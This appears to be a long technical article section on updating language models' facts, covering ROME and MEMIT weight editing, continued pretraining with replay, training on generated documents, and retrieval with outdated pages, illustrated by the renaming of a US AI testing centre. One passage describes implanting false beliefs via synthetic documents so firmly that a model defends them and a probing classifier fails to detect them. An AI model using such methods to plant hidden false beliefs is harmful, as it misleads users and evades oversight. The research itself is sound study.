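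An outdated answer key could understate the benefit of search in the hypothetical audit. Suppose the auditor graded against answers from July 1, 2026, and six of the 40 had changed by December. With search, the model gives the new answer to five of the six and the July answer to the other, so the old key lowers its score from 32 to 28. Without search or a date cue, it gives the July answer to four of the six and an even older one to the other two, so the old key raises its score from 17 to 21. The measured benefit of search shrinks from 15 questions to 7, although the model's answers are the same.

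## Changing a single fact in a model's weights

Suppose a model's training data end in early 2025, and in December 2026 a user asks it for the name of the US government's centre for testing advanced AI. The model answers "the US AI Safety Institute", but the right answer by then is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nobody would train a new model just to correct one name, so knowledge editing is an attempt to change only the weights that produce the old answer.

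An editing method starts from a triple of subject, relation and object, written (s, r, o), and replaces it with (s, r, o′), which has the same subject and relation but a new object. In this example:

- s is "the US government's centre for testing advanced AI"
- r is "has the name"
- o is "US AI Safety Institute"
- o′ is "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence"

Researchers have tested editing on facts about people, places, sport and companies. None of the experiments below edited facts about AI safety, so the remarks about the US centre are inferences from how the methods work.

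### Finding where a model recalls a fact

The founding method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It begins with causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to find the part of the network that recalls a fact:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save the internal state at every token and layer. The model continues with "Seattle".
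2. Run it again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved state at one token and layer. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

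Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. At the end of the subject's name, restoring feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention output. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers supply facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

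The feed-forward part ends with a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats this matrix as a store of keys and values. A key k is the list of numbers that enters the matrix when the model has read a subject, and the value v = Wk is the list that comes out, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To insert the new name, ROME takes three steps:

1. **Choose the key.** Run the model on the subject's description after each of 50 short random texts, and average the numbers that enter W at the description's last token. The average is the key k′.
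2. **Choose the value.** Leave the weights alone and search for an output v′ that makes the model continue "The US government's centre for testing advanced AI has the name" with the new name. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "The US government's centre for testing advanced AI is a", so that the model still treats the centre as a government body.
3. **Change the matrix** so that the key k′ produces the value v′.

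The formula for the last step is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, with Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′).

W′ is the edited matrix. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The sign ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix. Λ is a column proportional to the gap between the wanted value and the value the old matrix gives. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix. Multiplying W′ by k′ gives Wk′ + (v′ − Wk′) = v′, the wanted value.

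The formula also shows where side effects come from. For any other key k₂, the output moves by a fraction

((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk₂) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

of the same gap. If the key for Britain's AI institute resembled the American one closely enough to make this fraction 0.3, its output would shift by 30% of the change meant for the American centre. Dividing by C keeps such shifts as small as possible across the stored keys as a whole, but it can't make every one of them zero.

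Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false statements. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edit always made the new object more probable than the old one, and it did so in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old object, the old object was more probable in 78.1% of cases before editing and 75.4% after. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%.

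An edit works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits because they start from different subjects. A model edited to produce the name CAISSI may therefore be unable to answer "What is CAISSI?" Edited models also generate made-up details to fit the new fact. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

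Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update them. Its use as evidence about storage is disputed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where causal tracing locates a fact and where editing succeeds. If an edit succeeds in a layer where tracing did not locate the fact, that success doesn't show that the model stored the old fact there.

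### Many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), inserts thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8. The change to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and the desired one, the change to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

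In each layer, the change to the matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the gaps between their desired values and current outputs. C₀ serves the same purpose as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000. This constant sets how strongly the method protects what the layer already stores. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the layer to output each new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. Allowing some error lets MEMIT solve for a whole batch of new facts in one calculation.

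After MEMIT edited 10,000 real facts into GPT-J, the model correctly answered 96.7% of the original questions and 89.7% of the rephrased ones. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it correctly answered 21.0% of the original questions, down from 26.4% before any editing.

MEMIT also deteriorates when applied repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes editing GPT-J one fact at a time. ROME lost almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did, but the damage to neighbouring facts grew steadily with both methods.

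Later methods try to prevent this damage. AlphaEdit, now the usual baseline for comparison, restricts each change to directions that should leave the outputs for existing keys unchanged. WISE keeps edited copies of some weights beside the originals and chooses between them for each question. GRACE stores its corrections in a separate memory. By 2026 the most successful systems in published comparisons often left the original weights unchanged, so it is unclear whether they still count as model editing.

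### Four measures of a successful edit

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines four measures. Each is the share of questions in a given set that the edited model handles as it should.

| Measure | What counts as success | Example for the US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The new object in answer to the question used for the edit | "What is the name of the US government's centre for testing advanced AI?" |
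| Generality | The new object in answer to a rephrased question | "Which American body evaluates frontier models?" |
| Locality | The same answer as before the edit to an unrelated question | "What is the name of Britain's AI institute?" |
| Portability | The right answer to a question that depends on the new fact | "What do the letters SI stand for in the American centre's name?" |

Locality compares the edited model with the original, so an edited model can score 100% and still have many outdated facts. For example, if the original model still gave the British institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, an edit that left this error in place would not lower the score.

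### What changes along with the name

A ripple effect is another fact that must change when one fact changes. The renaming of the US centre has several possible ripple effects, and they don't all behave the same way.

| Related fact | Before the 2025 renaming | December 2026 | Does the new name imply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym | US AISI | CAISSI | Yes |
| Mission | Safety and national security | Contact point for industry, standards, security tests, competition with other countries | No |
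| Partner group | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium | No |
| Parent agency | NIST | NIST | No change |
| Signatory of the August 2024 testing agreements | US AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute, under its name at the time | Must not change |

The new acronym can be worked out from the new name alone, but how much the mission should change depends on which old name the model started with. SSTI, a US non-profit concerned with technology and economic development, reported in 2025 that the government had adjusted the institute's priorities when it became CAISI. The tasks SSTI listed then are largely the ones on NIST's current CAISSI page, with "AI" changed to "SI". Although the new object is the same in both cases, an edit from "US AI Safety Institute" to "CAISSI" should therefore also change the mission, while an edit from "CAISI" to "CAISSI" should change little more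 than its wording.

People also disagreed about how much the mission had changed in 2025. FedScoop described the renaming as a pivot away from "safety". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Anyone updating a model's description of the mission first has to decide how much it changed, and a formula for changing weights can't help with that decision.

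According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), NIST dropped "AI Safety Institute" from the name of the institute's partner consortium in May 2026 and gave the consortium a broader focus on measurement, innovation and adoption. This happened almost a year after the institute was first renamed. An editing method that assumed a consortium always shares its institute's name would have given the consortium the wrong name during that time.

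### Why the triple needs a date

A user who asks what the American signatory of the August 2024 testing agreements was called at the time should still hear "the US AI Safety Institute". The edited triple contains only the new name, with no record that the old one was ever right. A record that could support both answers needs dates:

| Subject | Relation | Object | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
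| US centre | Name | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | June 2025 |
| US centre | Name | CAISI | June 2025 | Between July and October 2026 |
| US centre | Name | CAISSI | Between July and October 2026 | Still in use |

MEMIT can't accept these three rows as undated triples because its definition of a valid set of edits excludes two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects. This rule is meant to prevent contradictions, such as Michael Jordan playing both baseball and football, but it also excludes an accurate record of a fact that changed over time.

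It is difficult to make a ROME edit depend on the year by putting the year in the prompt. ROME takes its key at the last token of the subject, and these models process text from left to right, so a year that comes after the subject can't affect the key. The edited layer then returns the same new value whether the question ends in "in 2024" or "in 2026". A year before the subject can affect the key, but ROME averages the key over random openings so that the edit will work whatever comes first.

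Later layers could still use the year to choose between the names if the value contained both. The standard procedure does nothing to put both there, because the search for v′ optimizes only for the new name. A researcher could add dated questions to the search, with "US AI Safety Institute" as the right answer for 2024. This would be a sensible extension, but the edit would then insert several dated facts instead of a single triple.

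Some models don't need the edit. A model in parametric temporal conflict already has the newer name in its weights, and a date cue may be enough to make it output that name.

### Questions that depend on the new fact

MQuAKE is a set of questions that take several steps to answer and whose answers should change after an edit. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) gives an example of the kind of inference it tests. After an edit that replaces Rishi Sunak with Keir Starmer as British prime minister, the model should also name a different person as the prime minister's spouse.

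*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied edits from MQuAKE one after another and had the models write their answers freely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and EtCon is the paper's own method.

| Method | Edited fact itself | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| FT-M | 19.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
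| AlphaEdit | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| EtCon | 54.1 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 33.3 |

Even with the best method, the model answered two-step questions correctly less than half as often as questions about the edited fact itself. The number of steps does not reliably indicate how hard a question is. Before any editing, the base model answered 36.2% of the three-step questions and 85.4% of the four-step ones correctly according to the old facts, so some of the longer questions must be easy to guess. MEMIT's scores are weak evidence about multi-step reasoning, because the repeated edits had already destroyed the model's ability to give the edited fact.

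In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used software to generate questions about facts related to the edited ones. The software searched a database for regularities, such as that spouses tend to share a nationality, and a language model turned these into questions. Answers were scored by word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning in GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on related ones, while ROME in GPT-2 Medium scored 16.4 and 8.7.

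This is weaker evidence than the gap of 24 points suggests. The models date from 2019, and their scores on the edited facts were already low. The related answers also don't always follow from the edit. In the paper's main example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the test requires her husband's nationality to change too. Spouses often share a nationality, but one spouse's can change without the other's. A method that alters individual neurons reversed the pattern, scoring 1.3 on edited facts and 14.3 on related ones. Edits that the model hasn't learned can't explain its higher score on related facts, so many of these questions probably measure something else.

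Edits can also alter related facts that should stay the same. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. Edits to broad concepts often had this effect, and large sets of edits could leave a model contradicting itself. After an edit to the US centre's name, a model might also rename Britain's institute, or say that the US centre was already called CAISI in 2023.

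### Hundreds of edits in a row

The AI safety field changes continually, so a developer who relied on editing would have to keep doing it. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built a large-scale test of repeated editing called WikiBigEdit. They compared successive versions of the database Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions and answers. Many of the differences correct or add to old information, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's teacher, rather than record new events.

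ROME, MEMIT and R-ROME, a version of ROME designed to be more stable, all collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE avoided collapse but lost its gains over the first 10,000 updates, until it was no more accurate than the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of small added matrices did better than the specialised editors, especially when the researchers blended the results of successive rounds. Looking up the stored answers did best, but it took up to twice as long to run and barely helped with questions that combined two facts.

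A few hundred edits don't cover many changes, since renaming one institute already takes separate edits to its name, its acronym, its consortium and each part of its mission, plus more for the reverse direction. A developer could avoid some of the decay by returning to the original weights each time and applying all the accumulated edits in one MEMIT batch. The tests of long edit sequences don't rule this out, but the batch would still contain only undated triples.

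Ren and colleagues propose an explanation for the collapse. A model's internal state varies a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the spread in the widest direction was about 128 million times the spread in the narrowest. They measure the damage in a given direction by

relative change = size of the shift caused by the edit / typical size of the state in that direction.

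Suppose an edit shifts the state by 0.01 in each of two directions. If the state's typical size in the first direction is 10, the shift is a thousandth of that and probably harmless. If its typical size in the second is 0.001, the shift is ten times what the later layers normally receive. If successive edits push the same way, the relative change grows in proportion to the number of edits.

Such distortions are mathematically possible, but they may not matter, because a model may make little use of the directions in which its state hardly varies. Ren and colleagues found that larger relative changes were correlated with lower reliability, strongly for ROME (−0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96) but weakly for AlphaEdit. But both quantities would move together as edits accumulate, even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues call their account a hypothesis that further tests could refute, and they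 don't reject weight editing altogether.

In their experiments, after a long sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit had a reliability of 69.5% but a portability of only 8.6%. Most other weight-editing methods fell to almost zero on every measure. For events that change several facts at once, as the renaming of the US centre did, most methods struggled with even a single edit.

Models that reason in writing before they answer are also difficult to edit. In a reasoning model based on Llama, ROME's reliability fell from 36% for single edits to 1% for a sequence of edits. After 100 edits with ROME, the model could hardly solve mathematical problems any more, though AlphaEdit left this ability almost intact. Some edits produced the right next word, but the model then returned to the outdated fact in its reasoning.

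### Right in the test, wrong in free text

Many editing studies test models with teacher forcing, in which the software supplies the correct answer up to each word and checks whether the model predicts the next one. This can hide the error that matters. Suppose the correct answer is "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", and each of its nine words is one token. If the edited model predicts "AI" after "Center for", as in the 2025 name, but gets every other word right once the test has supplied "Advancing", it scores eight out of nine, or 89%. Generating the name without the test's help, it would produce "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

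Li and colleagues measured how well edits work when the model writes freely. After 1,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, reliability was 18.7% for AlphaEdit and 16.6% for fine-tuning. They argue that the weights may contain the new fact even though the model doesn't use it when it continues from text it has already written.

Their remedy, EtCon, adds a second stage of training:

1. **Edit.** Fine-tune a few feed-forward layers on the model's own reasoning followed by the new answer, with a limit on how far each step can raise a word's probability.
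2. **Consolidate.** Have the model write several complete answers to each question, and reinforce those that reach the new fact without contradicting themselves or adding irrelevant text.

Consolidation alone raised the reliability of fine-tuning from 16.6% to 62.9% and of AlphaEdit from 18.7% to 50.4%. It raised the reliability of an unedited model only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so most of the improvement depended on the edits. The complete method reached 73.5% after 1,000 edits and 58.2% after 3,000.

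Without the penalty for extra text, the model sometimes gave both the old and the new fact, which would let it count as right either way. Without the reward for consistency, it often stated the new fact and then went back to the old one. An answer such as "CAISSI, that is, the US AI Safety Institute" would be hard to grade, since a reader might take it as a helpful explanation or as a sign of confusion.

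EtCon is the best evidence that weight edits can hold up when a model writes freely, but it gives up much of the simplicity that made weight editing appealing. ROME calculates one small change to one matrix, while EtCon needs a round of reinforcement learning. EtCon also reports that this training can't repair a model that earlier edits have already ruined.

### Are the tests fair?

Defenders of editing can object that many tests use false facts. A model is trained on thousands of pages that place the Space Needle in Seattle, and an edit that moves it to Paris has to overcome all of them. An edit that gives a government centre its new name contradicts far less of the training text. False facts also have no real consequences to check, since nobody can say who would have designed the Space Needle if it stood in Paris.

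Pohl and colleagues explain, though, that false facts were chosen because unedited models often already favoured the right answers in the older test of real facts, so success on it proved little. WikiBigEdit also answers part of the objection, because ROME and MEMIT still collapsed on its updates, which came from a real database. The objection is stronger against tests of ripple effects, where someone has to decide what should follow from an event that never happened.

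Scoring is a more serious problem. Pohl and colleagues inserted 16 facts at a time into GPT-J and graded four methods on CounterFact. MEMIT came first when they compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, as its developers do. It came third when the model wrote freely and last when they checked each word under teacher forcing. Searching free text for the expected word also produces errors. One model, asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked, got credit for "Rome" because it later mentioned the city as his birthplace.

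The results of three AlphaEdit studies differ widely, even though all three used long sequences of edits from the same question set, zsRE, in models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. One of the studies is *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026).

| Study | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | 91.4% | 57.3% | 37.9% |
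| Ren and colleagues | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 18.7% | 14.0% | 6.3% |

The locality figures aren't comparable, because Jung and colleagues give an unedited model 100%, as the definition requires, while Li and colleagues give one 38.6%. Li and colleagues must have graded the model's answers for correctness instead of checking whether the answers had changed. The differences in reliability could come from the grading, the number of edits or the settings, to which AlphaEdit is sensitive. Li and colleagues measured its reliability on CounterFact as 61.0% in a Llama model and zero in a Qwen model. A developer can't predict from any of these numbers how well AlphaEdit would rename the US centre in a different model.

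The other reply is that newer methods have overcome the problem. Jung and colleagues' own method, LightEdit, scored at least 94% on all three measures in the same test. But LightEdit doesn't change the model's weights. It stores the new facts separately, adds the relevant ones to the prompt and lowers the probability of the first word of the old answer. Its success supports the critics' main conclusion, that it is safest to keep a changed fact outside the weights.

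### Which facts about AI safety fit into a triple?

A triple suits a fact that has exactly one correct object at a time, but much of what people want to know about the AI safety field doesn't fit that form.

| Kind of fact | Example | Does a triple fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | What the US centre is called | Yes, if no one asks about the past |
| Post with one holder | Who directs the Quillon Institute | Yes, with the same limit |
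| Parent body | Which department Britain's AI institute belongs to | Yes, with the same limit |
| Post in a closed team | Who leads OpenAI's Superalignment team | Poorly; the right object is "nobody", and the model must also stop describing the team in the present tense |
| List of partners | Which companies have testing agreements with the US centre | No, because the relation has several objects |
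| Policy revised in part | What OpenAI's Model Spec requires | Only one clause at a time |
| Argument | Why AI supposedly can't make an unskilled person a dangerous hacker | No |

Lists are a problem for editing methods and for the tests of those methods. Thede and colleagues removed every case from WikiBigEdit in which one subject and relation had several objects, so it doesn't test how well editing handles a list of partners.

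An abandoned argument is the hardest case. The Quillon Institute, for example, withdrew an argument about AI and hacking that rested on the premise that no AI program can write working software. The triple (Quillon Institute, position on AI and hacking, withdrawn) can record the withdrawal, and the model might then answer correctly when a user asks about the institute. But because the edit is tied to the institute's name, the model could still give the same argument as its own to a user who never mentions the institute.

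A developer could instead edit the premise to "AI programs can write working software". The subject of that edit, "AI programs", appears in many other sentences, and Luo and colleagues found that edits to broad concepts are the most likely to spread too far. The model would also have to stop using the old premise as a reason, without concluding that AI does make unskilled people dangerous. An edit can replace one object with another, but it can't mark a conclusion as open again because one of its supports is gone.

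## Updating a model with new text or with facts supplied at answer time

A short document can include details that an edited triple leaves out. For example, one news story can give the US centre's old and new names, the date of the change and the tasks that carried over. A developer can train a model on such text, which changes its weights, or add the text to the prompt when a user asks a question.

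### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining trains an existing model further on newer text, still by next-token prediction. It takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch, but the model can forget what it learned earlier. Developers limit this forgetting by mixing older text into each new round of training, a method called replay.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first of 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, which run from May 2013 to July 2024. They then updated it once for each later month, using 440 billion tokens in all. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of data, which together took 2.6 times as many tokens.

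The table shows how much worse each approach predicted web text than a model trained from scratch on data from every month up to July 2024. The figures are differences in log-perplexity, so 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher, and a negative figure means the approach predicted the text better than that model. In the two replay runs, the size of the training steps also shrank from round to round.

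| Training text in each round | Current month | Earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New month only | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| Half new month, half replay | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.050 | −0.003 |
| New model from scratch about every two years | 0.037 | −0.003 |

When half of each round was replay, the updated model matched the retrained ones on older text and beat them on current text. The retrained models did slightly better on a set of 22 general tests, scoring 50.6% against 49.3%.

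The study doesn't identify the best interval between updates, because every updated model had a monthly schedule. Two years is too long for some facts about AI safety. The US centre was called CAISI for at most 16 months, so a developer who retrained every two years could have missed that name.

Replaying old text also brings back outdated facts. Suppose four pages a month appeared up to June 2026, first the 432 naming Ana Ruiz and then the 20 naming Tom Berg. If the June training round draws equally on every month, Berg gets 4.4% of the mentions, the same as in the whole corpus. If half of the round's text comes from June and the rest is spread evenly over the earlier months, his share rises to about 52%.

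Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off between subjects. Replay improved predictions of answers on a mathematics forum, where old pages stay useful, but worsened predictions of the documentation for PyTorch, a programming library that changes quickly. The AI safety field has both kinds of material, because its arguments can stay relevant for decades while its office-holders can change within months. A developer might therefore want less replay for news about institutions than for research papers, though nobody has tested this.

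A monthly update doesn't make a model current to the month. On factual text from Wikipedia, the models often did best on a given month's material years after training on that month's crawl. Li and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because they found it hard to get a clear signal from accuracy tests at this scale. Their results don't show whether an updated model would give the current director's name when asked.

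### Documents written to teach a fact

Continued pretraining depends on people having written enough about a change. Developers can avoid the wait by having a language model write the documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, examined how firmly a model holds a fact that it learns this way. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the fact is true, with its background and consequences.
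2. Have a model turn them into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook chapters.
3. Fine-tune the target model on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

One study taught 24 false statements to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and compared the result with a persuasive system prompt and with weight edits by AlphaEdit. The tests included practical tasks that depended on the statement and a four-turn debate in which a second model argued against it.

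AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The prompted model used the statement in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. The model trained on documents usually kept to it, sometimes defending it with details from the invented background. Training on documents worked less well for statements that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity.

The model learned statements about events after its cutoff best. Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier to find any difference in a smaller model's internal state between true statements and the false ones it had learned. The classifier failed on every false statement about events after the cutoff, and on three of five about earlier events. This is encouraging for news about AI safety, which is mostly about events after the cutoff. But the invented events were plausible, and even before this training the model tended to treat many of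 them as true. A less expected fact, such as the existence of a government "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", may be harder to teach to a model with a 2025 cutoff.

This firmness is also a risk, because a developer whose documents contained a mistake about an institute would produce a model that users couldn't easily correct. The model in the study defended the statements it was taught even though all of them were false. A fact that changed again after the training might also be harder to replace, though the study didn't test a second change.

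This training takes a lot of text to teach a single fact. The documents average about 500 tokens each in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used a similar procedure, so 40,000 of them come to about 20 million tokens. Training on them also biases the model's internal state towards the taught subject. Using fewer documents or adding more ordinary text reduces this bias.

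*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant that requires fewer resources. The method trains a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with the relevant fact in the system prompt, so that the model learns to accept facts it finds there. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned the supplied facts when a user argued with it over several turns.

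### Testing with invented futures

To test whether a model can learn a new fact, researchers need a fact it hasn't already learned. Real changes soon enter the training data of newer models. Deliberately false statements avoid that problem, but they have no clear consequences to test, as with the edit that changed the Space Needle's location to Paris.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARALLELEVENTS, a benchmark of invented events set between 2030 and 2035, including elections, natural disasters and a football World Cup. A language model generated the events from the structure of real ones in Wikidata. People then checked them for consistency, for example that a typhoon's severity matched its wind speed and that no two disasters shared a time and place. They discarded about 27% of the events and corrected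 35% of the people, places and other entities in the rest. The work took about 350 hours.

There are three kinds of questions. Single-fact questions ask for one detail, such as a wind speed. Multi-step questions combine about three facts on average. Consequence questions ask what effects an event would have, such as on the economy.

The design tests learning cleanly, but it is a weaker test of replacing what a model has already learned. Only 0.39% of the pairs of entities linked by its facts appear together in 1,000 or more Wikipedia articles, so there is little old text to overcome. Updating a model trained on hundreds of pages naming Ana Ruiz is harder.

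### How SYNAPSE trains a model

Zheng and colleagues' training method, SYNAPSE, has two main stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news articles about each event, and the target model trains on them by next-token prediction. In the second, GPT-4.1 writes questions with two answers each, and the target model learns to prefer one of the two.

In some pairs, the preferred answer gives some reasoning and then the new fact, while the rejected answer is outdated, made up or a needless refusal. For the US centre's name, the preferred answer would give "CAISSI", and the rejected answers would be "CAISI", "the Federal AI Testing Office" and "I don't know". In other pairs, the question is about something the model can't know, and the preferred answer is to decline.

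For each pair, the second stage reduces the penalty

−log σ(β[log(p / p₀) − log(q / q₀)]),

where p and q are the model's current probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers, p₀ and q₀ are the probabilities before this stage, and σ is the logistic function. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how strongly each change counts. The penalty starts at 0.693. If training doubles the probability of "CAISSI" and halves that of "CAISI", it falls to about 0.626. The method also trains directly on the preferred answers and adds general examples to protect the model's other abilities.

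The main experiment taught 542 facts to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B. IKE puts retrieved facts in the prompt, 32 in this test, without changing the model's weights.

| Method | All questions | Single fact | Multi-step | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 64.2 | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| SYNAPSE | 73.7 | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 |
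| SYNAPSE with 10 retrieved facts | 79.8 | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 |

SYNAPSE's lead over the average of two prompt-based methods was 10.4 points for Llama, 7.2 for Olmo 3 and 25.3 for Gemma 3. These leads average about 14.3 points, but the paper gives the overall gain as 14.23 in some places and 14.32 in another. Against IKE alone, the better of the two methods, SYNAPSE led by 9.4 points for Llama and 5.3 for Olmo 3.

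Nearly all of Llama's gain over IKE came from the consequence questions, where an answer counts as correct if it names a relevant effect and its direction. GPT-4.1 wrote training questions of the same general kind, so the model may partly have learned what such answers look like. Zheng and colleagues reply that ordinary fine-tuning on the same material did no better than IKE. The single-fact scores matter more for facts like the name of an institute or its director, and on those IKE beat SYNAPSE unless SYNAPSE also had retrieved facts. Most of the questions that only the prompt-based methods got right required exact numbers.

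In a smaller test with 150 facts, each stage alone reached 70.5%, while the full method reached 85.6%. A model trained only on the articles declined to answer just 1.4% of unanswerable questions, so it would probably have made up a name if asked who directs an institute that has closed.

Preparing 542 facts and training on them took about 26 hours with two high-end graphics processors. Llama's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, fell from 44.5% to 43.8%, and Olmo's fell from 40.9% to 37.4%. Zheng and colleagues added all the facts at once and didn't test repeated updates, which a model would need to keep up with the AI safety field. Weight editing broke down under repeated updates.

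### Retrieval and outdated pages

With editing methods that look up new facts in a store, such as MeLLo and PokeMQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.09% of the questions in PARALLELEVENTS correctly and declined to answer 72.53%. Zheng and colleagues say in one passage that the model declined even when relevant facts were present, and in another that the methods often failed to retrieve those facts. Both can be true if the facts were in the store but didn't always reach the prompt.

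Retrieval does not always score this low. With IKE, which also retrieves facts, the same model answered 95.5% of the single-fact questions. Combining retrieval with training gave the best overall result.

Those stores contained only current facts, but the web also contains outdated ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from changes between monthly versions of Wikipedia and gave models a passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages. They then added one outdated passage. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to favour the most recent information.

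| Model | Correct without outdated passage | Correct with it | Wrong without it | Wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 80.8% | 4.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 68.5% | 4.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model answered "I don't know." When a search found only outdated passages, the models gave more wrong answers than when it found nothing useful, because they stopped answering "I don't know."

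In a simulated search engine, favouring newer pages cut the chance of an outdated page appearing in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but it also cut the chance of finding a current one from 87% to 70%. The best order of passages varied by model. When the prompt included only two passages, one current and one outdated, Llama 70B did better with the current one first, while Qwen did much better with it last.

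Those models date from 2024, and old pages mislead newer ones less. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini, with search switched off, a fixed set of documents for each question. Its accuracy was 70.8% with only the documents that contained the answer and 64.6% after they added outdated ones. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when they also added newer pages on slightly different subjects, and to 43.1% when they then added fabricated pages and old pages with new dates.

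The model relied heavily on dates and sources. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of current and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Accurate dates therefore help a model, but a recent date on outdated text, such as the footer of the AI Security Institute's letter, can mislead it.

How much a model reads also affects whether its answers are outdated. Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own search tool, answered from search-result excerpts without opening a page in 53.6% of cases. When they gave seven model configurations the same search results, 6.4% of answers based only on excerpts were outdated, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. Some of that difference may be due to differences between the models, because the weakest one also opened the fewest pages.

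Search can also lead a model to give a current fact when the question is about the past. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) reports that models with web search did worse on questions about earlier versions of laws than on questions about recent ones, apparently because search engines favour newer pages. Similarly, a model asked who signed the August 2024 testing agreements could answer CAISI, a name the US AI Safety Institute took only in 2025.

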